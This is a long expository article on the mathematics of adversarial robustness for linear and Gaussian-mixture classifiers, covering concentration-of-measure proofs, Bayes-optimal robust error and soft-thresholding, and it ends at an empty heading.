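# Gaussian-mixture classification and the Bayes-optimal robust error: does concentration of measure explain adversarial vulnerability in overparameterised models?

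## Robust error, Gaussian mixtures and the question

A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" or "dog" to a photograph. An adversarial perturbation is a size-limited change to an input that an attacker chooses to make the classifier err. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with noticing in 2013 that nearly imperceptible changes to an image could make a neural network mislabel it with high confidence.

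Researchers have proposed many causes since, two of which recur often. One is overparameterisation. Modern networks usually have more trained weights than training examples, so they can fit noise. The other is concentration of measure, a feature of many high-dimensional distributions by which almost all inputs lie close to any set of inputs that is not negligibly rare. Neither is easy to test on photographs, because nobody can write down their distribution or compute how well the best possible classifier would resist attack. For data drawn from two Gaussian clouds, theorists can calculate both the best possible resistance to attack and the performance of a trained linear classifier, which is why much of the theory starts there.

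### Budgets, norms and two kinds of error

An input is a vector x with d coordinates, such as the brightness of d pixels, and the attacker adds a vector δ to it. The perturbation budget ε caps the size of δ in a stated norm. The l2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is ordinary Euclidean length. The l-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single coordinate. The same ε allows quite different attacks under the two norms. With d = 10,000 and an l-infinity budget of 0.01, the attacker may shift every coordinate by 0.01 at once. δ then has Euclidean length 1, a hundred times what an l2 budget of 0.01 would allow.

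The standard error of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels a fresh input as it is. The robust error is the probability that it mislabels the input after the worst perturbation within the budget. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, write this as

robust error = P( some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε makes the classifier's label for x + δ differ from y ),

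where y is the label that x came with. Setting ε to zero gives back the standard error. The robust error can never be lower, since leaving the input alone is one of the attacker's options.

In two dimensions, a linear classifier is a straight line drawn between a cloud of red dots and a cloud of blue dots. The standard error is the fraction of dots on the wrong side of the line. An l2 attacker who can move each dot by up to ε can push dots less than ε from the line across it, so the robust error also counts the dots that are on the correct side but within this distance.

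### The mixture and the formula for a linear classifier

In the balanced two-class Gaussian mixture, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is x = yμ + σz, where μ is a fixed vector, σ is the noise level and z has d independent standard normal coordinates. Class +1 is therefore centred at μ and class −1 at −μ.

A linear classifier with weight vector w computes the score w·x, the weighted sum of the coordinates of x, and predicts the sign of the score. The margin y(w·x) is positive exactly when the prediction matches the true label y.

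Adding δ changes the margin by y(w·δ), and Hölder's inequality gives the bound |w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖‖w‖∗, where ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm of the weights. For an l2 attack the dual norm is the l2 norm ‖w‖₂, and for an l-infinity attack it is the l1 norm ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker can always reach this bound, and *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) gives the perturbations that do so. Under l2, the attacker moves the input a distance ε parallel to the weight vector, in the direction that lowers the margin, so δ = −yεw/‖w‖₂. Under l-infinity, the attacker moves every coordinate by ε in whichever direction lowers the margin, so δ = −yε sign(w). (The fast gradient sign method, an early attack on neural networks, takes this same l-infinity step after replacing the network with a linear approximation.) In both cases the worst possible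 margin is y(w·x) − ε‖w‖∗, so the attack can lower the margin by the same amount for every input.

The rest is a fact about normal variables. Since x = yμ + σz, the margin before the attack is normal with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. The attack succeeds when that margin falls below ε‖w‖∗. Writing Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t,

robust error = Φ( −(w·μ − ε‖w‖∗) / (σ‖w‖₂) ).

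In *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022) prove a more general version that allows correlated noise. They state it in terms of accuracy, which is one minus the error.

The robust error depends on the direction of w but not its length. For l2 attacks, it is Φ(−(a‖μ‖₂ − ε)/σ), where the alignment a is the cosine of the angle between w and μ. The classifier affects this error only through a. For l-infinity attacks, the error also depends on the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is 1 when only one weight is non-zero and √d when all the weights have the same size.

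When ‖μ‖₂ = 3 and σ = 1, a perfectly aligned classifier has a standard error of 0.13% and a robust error of 2.3% under an l2 budget of 1. With alignment 0.5, the standard error is 6.7% and the robust error is 30.9%. With the same ‖μ‖₂ and σ, if d = 10,000 and all coordinates of μ are equal (0.03 each), an l-infinity budget of 0.02 raises the perfectly aligned classifier's error from 0.13% to 15.9%. This budget is only a fiftieth of the noise standard deviation in each coordinate, but the 10,000 small shifts all move the score in the same direction.

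### The part nobody can avoid and the rest

Some robust error would remain even for a classifier whose designer knew μ and σ exactly. The Bayes-optimal robust error is the lowest robust error that any classifier can reach when the data distribution is known. Dan and colleagues define the excess as what is left after subtracting it:

robust error of a trained classifier = Bayes-optimal robust error + excess robust error.

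The excess is never negative, and it remains the usual measure. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, uses it to evaluate a simplified version of the transformer, the architecture behind language models. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites excess-risk bounds for Gaussian mixtures and for neural networks. In the l2 example, the perfectly aligned classifier attains the minimum robust error of 2.3%, so 28.6 points of the half-aligned classifier's 30.9% are excess.

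The split roughly sorts four possible causes of vulnerability by which part of the error they affect. The geometry of the data, meaning how far apart the clouds are compared with the noise and the budget, determines the Bayes-optimal part. Too few samples, too many parameters and the particular solution that training selects can add only to the excess. Geometry also affects the excess, because the direction of μ is easier to learn when the clouds are far apart.

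*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) gives a finer division for a related model, in which the inputs come from a single Gaussian and a linear rule generates the labels. The statistical gap is the misalignment that even the best possible estimator would have, given the samples available. The algorithmic gap is the further misalignment of the estimator actually used. Too few samples contribute to the first gap and a poor training method to the second, but the number of parameters has no obvious place in this scheme, which is one reason it needs separate treatment.

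### Inputs, samples and parameters

The input dimension is d, the sample size is n, and the parameter count N is the number of trained weights. A model is overparameterised when N is greater than n.

A linear classifier has one weight per input coordinate, so the number of weights N equals the input dimension d. With 10,000 training images, a linear classifier for colour images is underparameterised at 32 × 32 pixels, where it has 3,072 weights, and overparameterised at 96 × 96, where it has 27,648. But the larger images also give the attacker nine times as many coordinates to change, and they have a different distribution. If the robust error rises, we can't tell whether the extra weights or the extra coordinates caused the increase. Hassani and Javanmard (2022) make this objection to linear models in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* and study a network that avoids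 the problem. Its first layer turns the d inputs into N fixed random features, and training adjusts only the N weights on those features, so N can change while d stays fixed. *Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model* (2021) also criticises highly overparameterised linear models on raw data as unrealistic, because the attacker can perturb many more coordinates than there are training examples.

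The meaning of "overparameterised" also varies between papers. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi measure overparameterisation by d/n, which equals N/n in their linear model. Vilucchio and colleagues call a model overparameterised when it has more features than the hidden variables that generate the labels, regardless of n. Results for "more overparameterised" models in two papers may therefore come from varying different quantities.

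Whether vulnerability "grows with dimension" can also depend on the convention for setting the attack budget. A noise vector in the mixture has length about σ√d, so with σ = 1, an l2 budget of 1 is a tenth of the noise at d = 100 and a hundredth at d = 10,000. Kumano lets the l2 budget grow in proportion to √d but keeps it below ‖μ‖₂, so that the attacker cannot cancel the signal. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi set the budget as a fixed multiple of the size of μ, measured in the attacker's own norm.

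### Three meanings of "adversarial example"

So far an attack has succeeded when the classifier's answer differs from the label the input started with. Other authors use other tests. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use. Write h for the classifier, c for the true label, x for the original input and x′ for the perturbed one:

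- prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x), so the classifier changes its answer, right or wrong;
- error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the answer is wrong by the perturbed point's own true label;
- corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x), so the answer is wrong by the original label.

The definitions coincide if the classifier labels x correctly and the perturbation doesn't change the true label. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) consider both conditions nearly true for accurate classifiers and small perturbations, so they treat the definitions as nearly equivalent in practice.

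In theory, the two definitions of robustness can give very different results. Diochnos and colleagues worked out the case of monotone conjunctions, rules that output "yes" exactly when every feature in a chosen set of on/off features is on. Suppose the true rule uses 2 features, the learned rule uses 20, and inputs are random strings of on and off. An attacker must flip about 10 features on average to change the learned rule's output, but at most 3 to make that output wrong for the perturbed input.

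The definitions differ most for a perfect classifier. Its error region is empty, so under the error-region definition no attack on it can succeed at any budget. Under the other two definitions it may still be very vulnerable, since some inputs lie near the boundary between its answers. A theorem about error regions therefore has to assume that the classifier makes some mistakes, but a theorem about prediction change does not. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) accordingly treats prediction change separately from the error region. According to *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019), experimenters usually cannot measure robustness under the error-region definition, because perturbed points come without labels.

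The formula for the Gaussian mixture uses the original label, which affects what "Bayes-optimal" means here. In the mixture, the evidence that x carries about its class depends only on μ·x, so the best guess for an unperturbed input is the sign of μ·x. If that sign is defined as the true label, the perfectly aligned classifier has no error region. Yet with the original label, its robust error in the l2 example is 2.3%, against a standard error of 0.13%. The whole difference comes from attacks that push a point towards the other cloud and so change the evidence about its class, and it is reasonable to doubt that this is a defect in the classifier.

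Vilucchio and colleagues designed a measure to address that doubt. They call an attack consistent if it leaves the true score unchanged, and they count only the errors that consistent attacks can produce. For l2 attacks on the mixture, this restricts the attacker to directions perpendicular to μ. Such attacks don't increase the perfectly aligned classifier's error, but they raise the half-aligned classifier's error from 6.7% to 26.3%, compared with its full robust error of 30.9%. They present their measure as a lower bound on the vulnerability to attacks that preserve the label, with the ordinary robust error as the upper bound.

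### Two questions

Vilucchio and colleagues report the conventional wisdom that overparameterised models are easier to attack because they are flexible enough to fit noise. Ribeiro and Schön note that some researchers attribute vulnerability to high dimension, while others find that bigger models can be more robust. Hassani and Javanmard also found "rather conflicting messages" in earlier work.

A clean test of whether vulnerability grows with overparameterisation would fix the data distribution, d, n, the norm and the budget, then increase N and measure the robust error. The Bayes-optimal part of that error is a minimum over all classifiers of any size, so it does not depend on N. Any growth must be in the excess over that minimum.

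If there is growth, is concentration of measure the cause? Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it a commonly proposed explanation for adversarial examples. Isoperimetric inequalities turn this explanation into theorems by giving a lower bound on how much probability a set gains when it is enlarged by a given distance. But concentration is a property of the input distribution, and its definition does not involve N. In a linear model, N equals d, so an effect of dimension can easily be mistaken for an effect of the number of parameters. When N varies separately from d, an explanation by concentration must also show how additional weights change the trained classifier so that more inputs fall within the attacker's reach.

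## Concentration of measure and the proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable

Five papers from 2018 prove that, for certain data distributions, every classifier has adversarial examples. The proofs all start with a set of inputs that the attacker wants to reach, such as those the classifier gets wrong, and enlarge it by adding every point within ε of it. If the enlarged set has almost all the probability, the attacker can move almost any input into the original set by changing it by at most ε.

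### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

For a Gaussian cloud, mathematicians know exactly how slowly a set can grow. Let A be any set with probability a under a Gaussian with noise level σ in every coordinate, and let A_ε contain all points within Euclidean distance ε of A. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, trace to work of the mid-1970s, is

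P(A_ε) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(a) + ε/σ ),

where Φ⁻¹(a) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability a. Equality holds when A is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Membership of a half-space depends on a single coordinate, the one perpendicular to the boundary, and enlarging the set just moves the boundary by ε along that coordinate. Sets of any other shape grow at least as fast.

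Suppose σ = 1 and a classifier errs on 1% of points. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, at least half of all points lie within 2.33 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 4.65. These bounds are exact when the errors form a half-space, which is the best case for the defender. If the errors were instead the 1% of points farthest from the centre of a 3,072-dimensional cloud, the corresponding distances would be about 1.64 and 3.29.

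The dimension d does not appear in the inequality and matters only for judging whether 2.33 is a small distance. A typical point of the cloud has length about √d. For a 32 × 32 colour image (d = 3,072) this is 55, so 2.33 is about 4% of the typical length. For a 224 × 224 image (d = 150,528) the length is 388, and the share falls to 0.6%. In two dimensions, most points have length less than 2.33, so a perturbation of that size would not be small.

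In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) applied the inequality to real image networks. The distribution of photographs is unknown, but the distribution of one photograph plus Gaussian noise is exactly Gaussian. For five networks, they measured how often the noisy copies caused errors and how far the median noisy copy was from the nearest error that an attack could find. These distances were close to the largest that the inequality allows. So near a photograph, the networks' error sets grow much as half-spaces do, although the result is about noisy copies, not clean photographs.

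For other distributions, the concentration function replaces the formula. Prescott and colleagues write it as h(a, ε), the smallest probability that A_ε can have when A has probability at least a. A distribution is concentrated if h(a, ε) is close to 1 even when ε is small compared with the typical distance between points. Under the error-region definition, an answer is wrong if it differs from the perturbed point's own true label. Any classifier with standard error at least a then has robust error at least h(a, ε).

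The choice of norm matters a great deal. Prescott and colleagues proved that the same Gaussian lower bound holds for l-infinity attacks, with equality when the error set is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to one axis. If such a half-space has probability 1%, an l-infinity attacker needs a budget of 2.33σ to move half the points into it, which is enough to change every coordinate by more than twice its noise standard deviation. Tiny l-infinity budgets worked in the earlier 10,000-coordinate example because the classifier spread its weight over all the coordinates, which concentration alone does not force every classifier to do.

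### Proofs that start from the classifier's mistakes

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used the error-region definition to study two classes on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. Of all sets with a given area on a sphere, caps grow the slowest when expanded by a fixed distance. So if a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√d. The bound has a factor of 1/√d because the sphere's radius is 1 in every dimension, whereas the typical radius of a Gaussian cloud grows with d.

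With d = 500 and 99% accuracy, the formula gives a distance of 0.10, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. Reducing the error rate by a factor of a hundred thousand, to one in ten million, raises the distance only to 0.23. One of their trained networks made no errors on 20 million random test points, yet an attack that stayed on the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18.

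*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* extends the argument from spheres to any concentrated distribution, again using the error-region definition. Its proof uses concentration twice. Suppose that expanding any set of probability at least 50% by a distance b raises its probability above 99%, and that the error set E has probability 1%.

1. Enlarge E by b. If the result had less than half the probability, the points outside it would have more than half, and enlarging that outside set by b would cover more than 99%. But every outside point is more than b away from E, so the enlargement cannot touch E, and E would have less than 1%. That is a contradiction, so the enlarged E has at least half the probability.
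2. Enlarge it by b again. It now covers more than 99%.

An attacker with budget 2b can therefore reach an error from almost any point. For the Gaussian with σ = 1, b ≈ 2.33, so 2b ≈ 4.65, which matches the value found above.

The condition holds for normal Lévy families, which include Gaussians, spheres and the unit cube, as well as every distribution with independent coordinates if distance is the number of coordinates changed. In that last case, the attacker needs to change only on the order of √d of the d coordinates. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives an explicit inequality. For uniformly distributed inputs with 3,072 coordinates and an error set of probability 1%, it implies that changing about 170 coordinates is enough to move 99% of points into the error set.

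An attacker can use a nearby error only if they can find it. For distributions with independent coordinates, Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, gave an algorithm that finds an error with about as few changes as the theory guarantees. It needs only samples from the distribution and a way to test whether a point is an error, and its running time is polynomial in d and in the inverse of the error probability. Etesami and colleagues also proved that methods which fix all their test points in advance take exponential time, so blind sampling around the input is too slow. The algorithm's guarantee does not extend to photographs, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

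Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, placed the condition on each class separately, which matters for mixtures. An attack succeeds if the classifier's answer differs from the original label, and the result assumes that the classifier makes some errors on the class. The condition is Talagrand's transportation inequality, which says that the class distribution P can be rearranged into any other distribution ν by moving probability a root-mean-square distance of at most σ√(2 KL(ν‖P)). Here KL is the relative entropy, a measure of how much ν differs from P. Gaussians with noise level σ satisfy the inequality, as do uniform distributions on spheres with a suitable σ.

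Let ν be the class distribution restricted to its misclassified points. Its relative entropy with respect to the whole class is exactly log(1/err), where err is the standard error on the class. The whole class can therefore be moved onto the misclassified points over a typical distance of at most σ√(2 log(1/err)), which is 3.03σ at 1% error. Once the perturbation size exceeds this bound, robust accuracy falls at least as fast as a Gaussian tail. Guaranteeing that 99% of points are vulnerable takes 6.07σ instead of 4.65σ, because this argument covers more distributions.

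Dohmatob also gives an l-infinity version for every classifier, with the threshold divided by √d, but this version can't hold in general. One counterexample is a Gaussian class whose errors are the 1% of points with the lowest first coordinate. At d = 3,072 the stated threshold is 0.055σ, and even a shift of twice that size raises the error only to 1.3%. Classifiers that spread their weight evenly do show the √d gain, but the axis-aligned half-space of Prescott and colleagues shows that not all classifiers do.

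### Proofs that cover perfect classifiers

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses the prediction-change definition, so its theorem holds even for a classifier that makes no mistakes. It assumes that a smooth generative model g produces each image g(z) from a latent vector z with m independent standard normal coordinates. The Lipschitz constant L of g is the largest rate at which the image changes as z moves.

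If no answer covers more than half of the images, then for each answer the images that get some other answer have probability at least one half. The isoperimetric inequality applies to the corresponding sets of latent vectors, and L converts latent distances into image distances. The result is that a change of size at most η alters the answer for at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp( −η²/(2L²) )

of all images. For η = 2L this is 83%. After rescaling, a typical image has norm about √m, so 2L is a small change when g is smooth and m is large. Note that m counts latent coordinates and not pixels.

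The theorem holds for any way of labelling images, including a person's. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that if small perturbations cannot fool people, then no smooth model with a very high-dimensional latent space can describe natural images. For a generator with m = 100 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, their upper bound on the perturbation needed to change the label of the most vulnerable quarter of images was a tenth of the typical image norm. An attack on an ordinary network needed about a five-hundredth of that. They suspect that their estimate of smoothness makes the bound loose, but as it stands the bound explains little of the network's fragility.

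Shafahi and colleagues dropped the generative model and worked directly with pixel values between 0 and 1, so that images fill a d-dimensional unit cube. Each class c has a probability density that never exceeds U_c, where a uniform distribution has density 1. The classifier assigns at most half of the cube to c. An attack succeeds if the answer differs from the original label. Then a random input from class c is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within l2 distance ε with probability at least

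1 − U_c · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The proof starts from the part of the cube that the classifier does not assign to class c, which has at least half the volume. Expanding this part by ε therefore covers all but at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube. Since the density of class c is at most U_c, the fraction of its inputs outside the expanded region is at most U_c times that bound. (The published theorem has 2π in the exponent instead of π, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected.) With U_c = 1 and ε = 1, at least 99.3% of the class's inputs are vulnerable to a perturbation that is small compared with the cube's diagonal, which is about 55 at d = 3,072.

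These two theorems are broader than the ones about errors, but their conclusion is less troubling. When the classifier is perfect, a perturbation within the data that changes its answer also changes the true class. In that case, the theorems show that most inputs lie near a real boundary between classes.

### Where the proofs stop applying

The concentric spheres show what happens when the error set is empty. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) points out that these data are perfectly separable, and a classifier that cuts at radius 1.15 makes no errors at all. (Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the spheres theorem as covering even an optimal classifier, which is a mistake.)

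Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with squared activations, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 adjustable coefficients. The network classifies every point correctly exactly when all the coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million examples, all 500 were in this range, and the network had no adversarial examples in the error-region sense. After training on one million, the same network still made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of the coefficients were out of range and adversarial examples existed. The two runs had the same dimension and number of weights and differed only in sample size.

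The cube theorem gives a weaker bound when class densities grow with d. Suppose the pixels of dark images are independent and uniform between 0 and 0.5, and those of bright images between 0.5 and 1. Each class fills a fraction 2^(−d) of the cube, so U_c = 2^d, and at d = 3,072 the bound gives no information for any ε below about 26. These classes are easy to defend by thresholding the average brightness at 0.5. An attacker must then raise the average of a typical dark image by 0.25, which takes an l2 perturbation of about 13.9, whereas a budget of 1 was enough to reach almost every image when images were uniform over the whole cube.

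Shafahi and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits from MNIST by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, which multiplies d by b². They proved that the perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by a factor of b, exactly as the norm of the image does, so the extra dimensions make no fundamental difference. Ordinarily trained classifiers were nonetheless much easier to fool on the enlarged digits. The researchers attribute this to the training process, since the data had not become any harder to classify robustly. The theorems apply to real photographs only if the photographs are spread out enough, which has to be measured. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues find that image classes occupy a share of the cube that shrinks exponentially with resolution, and Pal and colleagues prove that such localisation is necessary for robustness.

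Like the dark and bright images, the Gaussian mixture is concentrated within each class but not as a whole. With ‖μ‖₂ = 3 and σ = 1, the half-space on the negative side of the boundary midway between the clouds has probability one half. Enlarging a half-space of that probability by a distance of 1 would raise its probability to 84% in a single Gaussian, but only to 51% in the mixture, because there is little probability between the clouds. With ‖μ‖₂ = 10, even an enlargement of 5 adds only about a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point to the original 50%. A theorem that requires the whole input distribution to be concentrated is therefore of no use for well-separated clouds.

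Applied within each class, as in Dohmatob's theorem, the inequality is useful again. For a linear classifier, the misclassified part of each cloud is a half-space, so the inequality becomes an equality for l2 attacks:

robust error = Φ( Φ⁻¹(standard error) + ε/σ ).

This is the earlier formula for linear classifiers in another form. Concentration determines how standard error converts into robust error, but the standard error itself depends on how far apart the clouds are and how well the classifier has learned the direction between them.

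### The missing parameter count

None of these theorems involves the parameter count N, the sample size or the training method. Each holds for all classifiers that meet its assumptions, so it gives the same guarantee for a network with a thousand weights as for one with a billion. Prescott and colleagues state that the limit on robustness is independent of the model class.

Within this framework, N could still matter if extra weights changed the standard error, or if they changed the shape of the error set so that it grows faster than a half-space. The second effect could be very large. Fawzi and colleagues considered a classifier whose two answers alternate like the squares of a checkerboard across the latent space. With 100 latent coordinates, more than 99% of points lie within 0.05 of the other answer, compared with 4% for a flat boundary through the centre, although each answer covers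 half the points in both cases. A flexible network could in principle learn something like the checkerboard, but we can't determine from an isoperimetric inequality whether training would produce it.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks on the spheres, using three designs that ranged from about half a million weights to 29 million, and training sets that ranged from 1,000 examples to an unlimited supply. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum possible for that error rate. The relationship between error rate and distance was the same for the largest design as for the smallest.

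## The lowest robust error any classifier can reach

The isoperimetric proofs show how many inputs an attacker can push into the region that a given classifier gets wrong. The Bayes-optimal robust error is the lowest robust error that any classifier can reach. For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, it can be computed exactly.

### Why the best label at a point depends on its neighbours

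Without an attacker, the best classifier picks the most likely class at each input x, and its choice at one input doesn't affect the error at another. With an attacker, the label given to x can also cause errors on inputs of other classes within ε of x.

Dobriban and colleagues illustrate the difference with three one-dimensional classes centred at −μ, 0 and μ, with shares of 35%, 30% and 35%. Suppose μ = 1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.4. The middle class is the most likely at x = 0, and the classifier with the lowest standard error predicts it between −0.35 and 0.35. This interval is so narrow that the attacker can push every input out of it, so the classifier gets every middle-class input wrong under attack. The attacker can also cause errors by pushing inputs from the outer classes into the interval. The classifier's robust error is 58.0%. A classifier that never predicts the middle class and splits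 the line at 0 has a robust error of 49.2%, although its standard error is slightly higher (41.1% against 39.8%).

### The l2 optimum and its proof

For two classes, let π be the share of class +1 and let q = ln((1 − π)/π), which is zero when the classes are balanced. With σ = 1 and an l2 budget ε smaller than ‖μ‖₂, Dobriban and colleagues proved that no classifier of any kind has a lower robust error than the one that predicts

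sign( (1 − ε/‖μ‖₂) μ·x − q/2 ).

This is the ordinary Bayes classifier for a mixture whose mean has shrunk from μ to (1 − ε/‖μ‖₂)μ. When the classes are balanced, the shrinking doesn't change the sign, so the classifier with the lowest standard error also has the lowest robust error. For a general noise level σ, its value is

Bayes-optimal robust error = Φ( −(‖μ‖₂ − ε)/σ ).

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) contains the same formula for clouds with arbitrary centres, except that half the distance between the centres replaces ‖μ‖₂.

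When ‖μ‖₂ = 3 and σ = 1, the lowest robust error is 0.13% at ε = 0, 2.3% at ε = 1, 15.9% at ε = 2 and 50% at ε = 3. An attacker with a budget of 3 can shift both class means to the origin, which makes the two distributions identical. For larger budgets the lowest robust error stays at 50%, because a classifier that always predicts the same class is wrong half the time whatever the attacker does.

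An attack multiplies the lowest error by a larger factor when the clouds are farther apart, as Dan and colleagues point out. An attack budget of 1 multiplies it by about 17 when ‖μ‖₂ = 3 and by about 15,000 when ‖μ‖₂ = 10. But in the second case the error only rises from about 10⁻²³ to 10⁻¹⁹, so the ratio alone can be misleading.

The proof of the l2 theorem starts from an arbitrary classifier and replaces it with a linear one that is at least as good.

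1. **Isoperimetry.** Let S₋ be the set of inputs that the classifier labels −1. The attacker succeeds on class +1 when the input lies within ε of S₋. Replace S₋ with a half-space H₋, perpendicular to μ and on the negative side, that has the same probability under the +1 cloud. Half-spaces grow the slowest, so the attacker now succeeds on class +1 no more often than before. Replace S₊, the set labelled +1, with a half-space H₊ on the positive side in the same way, this time matching its probability under the −1 cloud.
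2. **The Neyman–Pearson lemma.** The two half-spaces came from separate choices, so there might be a gap between them where inputs have no label. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests, rules this out. Of all sets with a given probability under the +1 cloud, H₋ has the largest probability under the −1 cloud. It therefore has at least as much as S₋. H₊ has exactly as much as S₊, so the two half-spaces together have probability at least 1 under the −1 cloud and must meet or overlap. Trimming the overlap can only reduce the errors, and it leaves a linear classifier.
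3. **Fisher's discriminant.** Only the position of the boundary along μ remains to be chosen. The worst attack moves every +1 input back by ε and every −1 input forward by ε. This is the ordinary problem of separating two Gaussians with centres at ±(‖μ‖₂ − ε), and Fisher's linear discriminant, the classical rule for equal-variance Gaussians, gives the best threshold.

The second step matters because isoperimetry alone would lead to a strange classifier. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) proves that, among all sets with a given small probability under the whole mixture, the one that grows the least is a half-space at the far end of one of the clouds. With ‖μ‖₂ = 3 and σ = 1, such a set with probability 1% begins about two noise standard deviations beyond the centre of a cloud. A classifier with this error set would misclassify only the most clear-cut inputs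 of one class.

Dobriban and colleagues also studied classifiers that are close to optimal. For one-dimensional data and decision regions made of intervals wider than 2ε, they showed that the robust error is at least the lowest standard error plus a penalty that grows as the regions depart from half-lines. They conclude that the expressive power of deep networks does not clearly help in this problem. The bound is loose, since even the best robust classifier has a robust error above the lowest standard error, but the main theorem already implies that no network can have a lower robust error than the best linear rule.

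### Other norms and soft-thresholding

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) solves the balanced problem for every norm and shows that a linear classifier is again optimal. In a short proof by Dan and colleagues, the attacker subtracts a fixed vector z, within the budget, from every +1 input and adds it to every −1 input. This produces an ordinary mixture with mean μ − z, on which no classifier has an error below Φ(−‖μ − z‖₂/σ). The attacker's best z minimises ‖μ − z‖₂.

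The linear classifier with weights w = μ − z reaches this bound. Because z is the point of the budget set closest to μ, no other point in the set has a larger inner product with w, so w·z = ε‖w‖∗. Substituting this into the formula for the robust error of a linear classifier gives Φ(−‖μ − z‖₂/σ).

Under l-infinity, the attacker can choose each coordinate of z separately. A coordinate of μ larger than ε in absolute value shrinks towards zero by ε, and a smaller one vanishes. Statisticians call this operation soft-thresholding. If η(μ) is the vector that remains, then

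Bayes-optimal robust error = Φ( −‖η(μ)‖₂/σ ).

Under an l-infinity budget, the lowest robust error depends on how the signal is spread over the coordinates. A dense mean with 10,000 coordinates of 0.03 and a sparse mean with a single coordinate of 3 both have length 3, so with σ = 1 both give a standard error of 0.135%. A budget of 0.01 reduces every dense coordinate to 0.02, which leaves a vector of length 2 and a robust error of 2.3%. The sparse mean falls only to 2.99, which gives a robust error of 0.139%. With a budget of 0.03, every dense coordinate falls to zero and no classifier can achieve a robust error below 50%, while the optimal robust error for the sparse mean is still only 0.15%.

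If some coordinates are large and others small, soft-thresholding also changes the direction of the best classifier. Suppose one coordinate of μ is 2.4 and 10,000 others are 0.018 each, which again gives a total length of 3. With a budget of 0.02, the optimal classifier ignores the small coordinates and has a robust error of 0.87%, while the ordinary Bayes classifier uses them all and has a robust error of 3.7%. But ignoring the small coordinates raises the standard error from 0.135% to 0.82%, so we have to choose between standard and robust accuracy even though the classes are balanced. Bhagoji and colleagues trace this conflict to a mismatch between the norm that limits the attacker and the shape of the noise. When the two match, as they do for l2 attacks and equal noise in every direction, the same classifier is optimal for every budget.

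The mismatch can also arise under l2 if the noise differs between directions. For a noise covariance matrix Σ, Kumano gives the optimal weights as (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity matrix and τ grows with the budget. At τ = 0 these are the ordinary Bayes weights, which rely heavily on low-noise coordinates. Suppose two coordinates have means 3 and 0.3 and noise standard deviations 1 and 0.1, so that both are equally informative. The ordinary Bayes classifier gives the second coordinate ten times the weight of the first. Its standard error is 0.001%, but an l2 budget of 0.5 exceeds the second coordinate's mean and raises the error to 24.5%. The optimal robust classifier gives the second coordinate about two-thirds of the weight of the first. Its robust error is 0.48%, though its standard error rises to 0.07%. Most of the ordinary classifier's robust error is therefore in excess of the optimum,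 and none of that excess comes from sampling error.

Less is known about l-infinity attacks on unbalanced classes. Dobriban and colleagues proved that soft-thresholding is still best among linear classifiers, but they could extend the result to all classifiers only when μ has a single non-zero coordinate. Their l2 proof does not apply here because it rotates the problem until only the direction of μ matters, and a rotation can change the l-infinity norm.

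Linear classifiers can fail badly when the set of allowed perturbations is not convex. *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) considers an attacker who may change a limited number of coordinates by any amount. One unlimited change can push a linear score past any threshold, so a good defence has to limit the influence of each coordinate.

### Pairing inputs from the two classes

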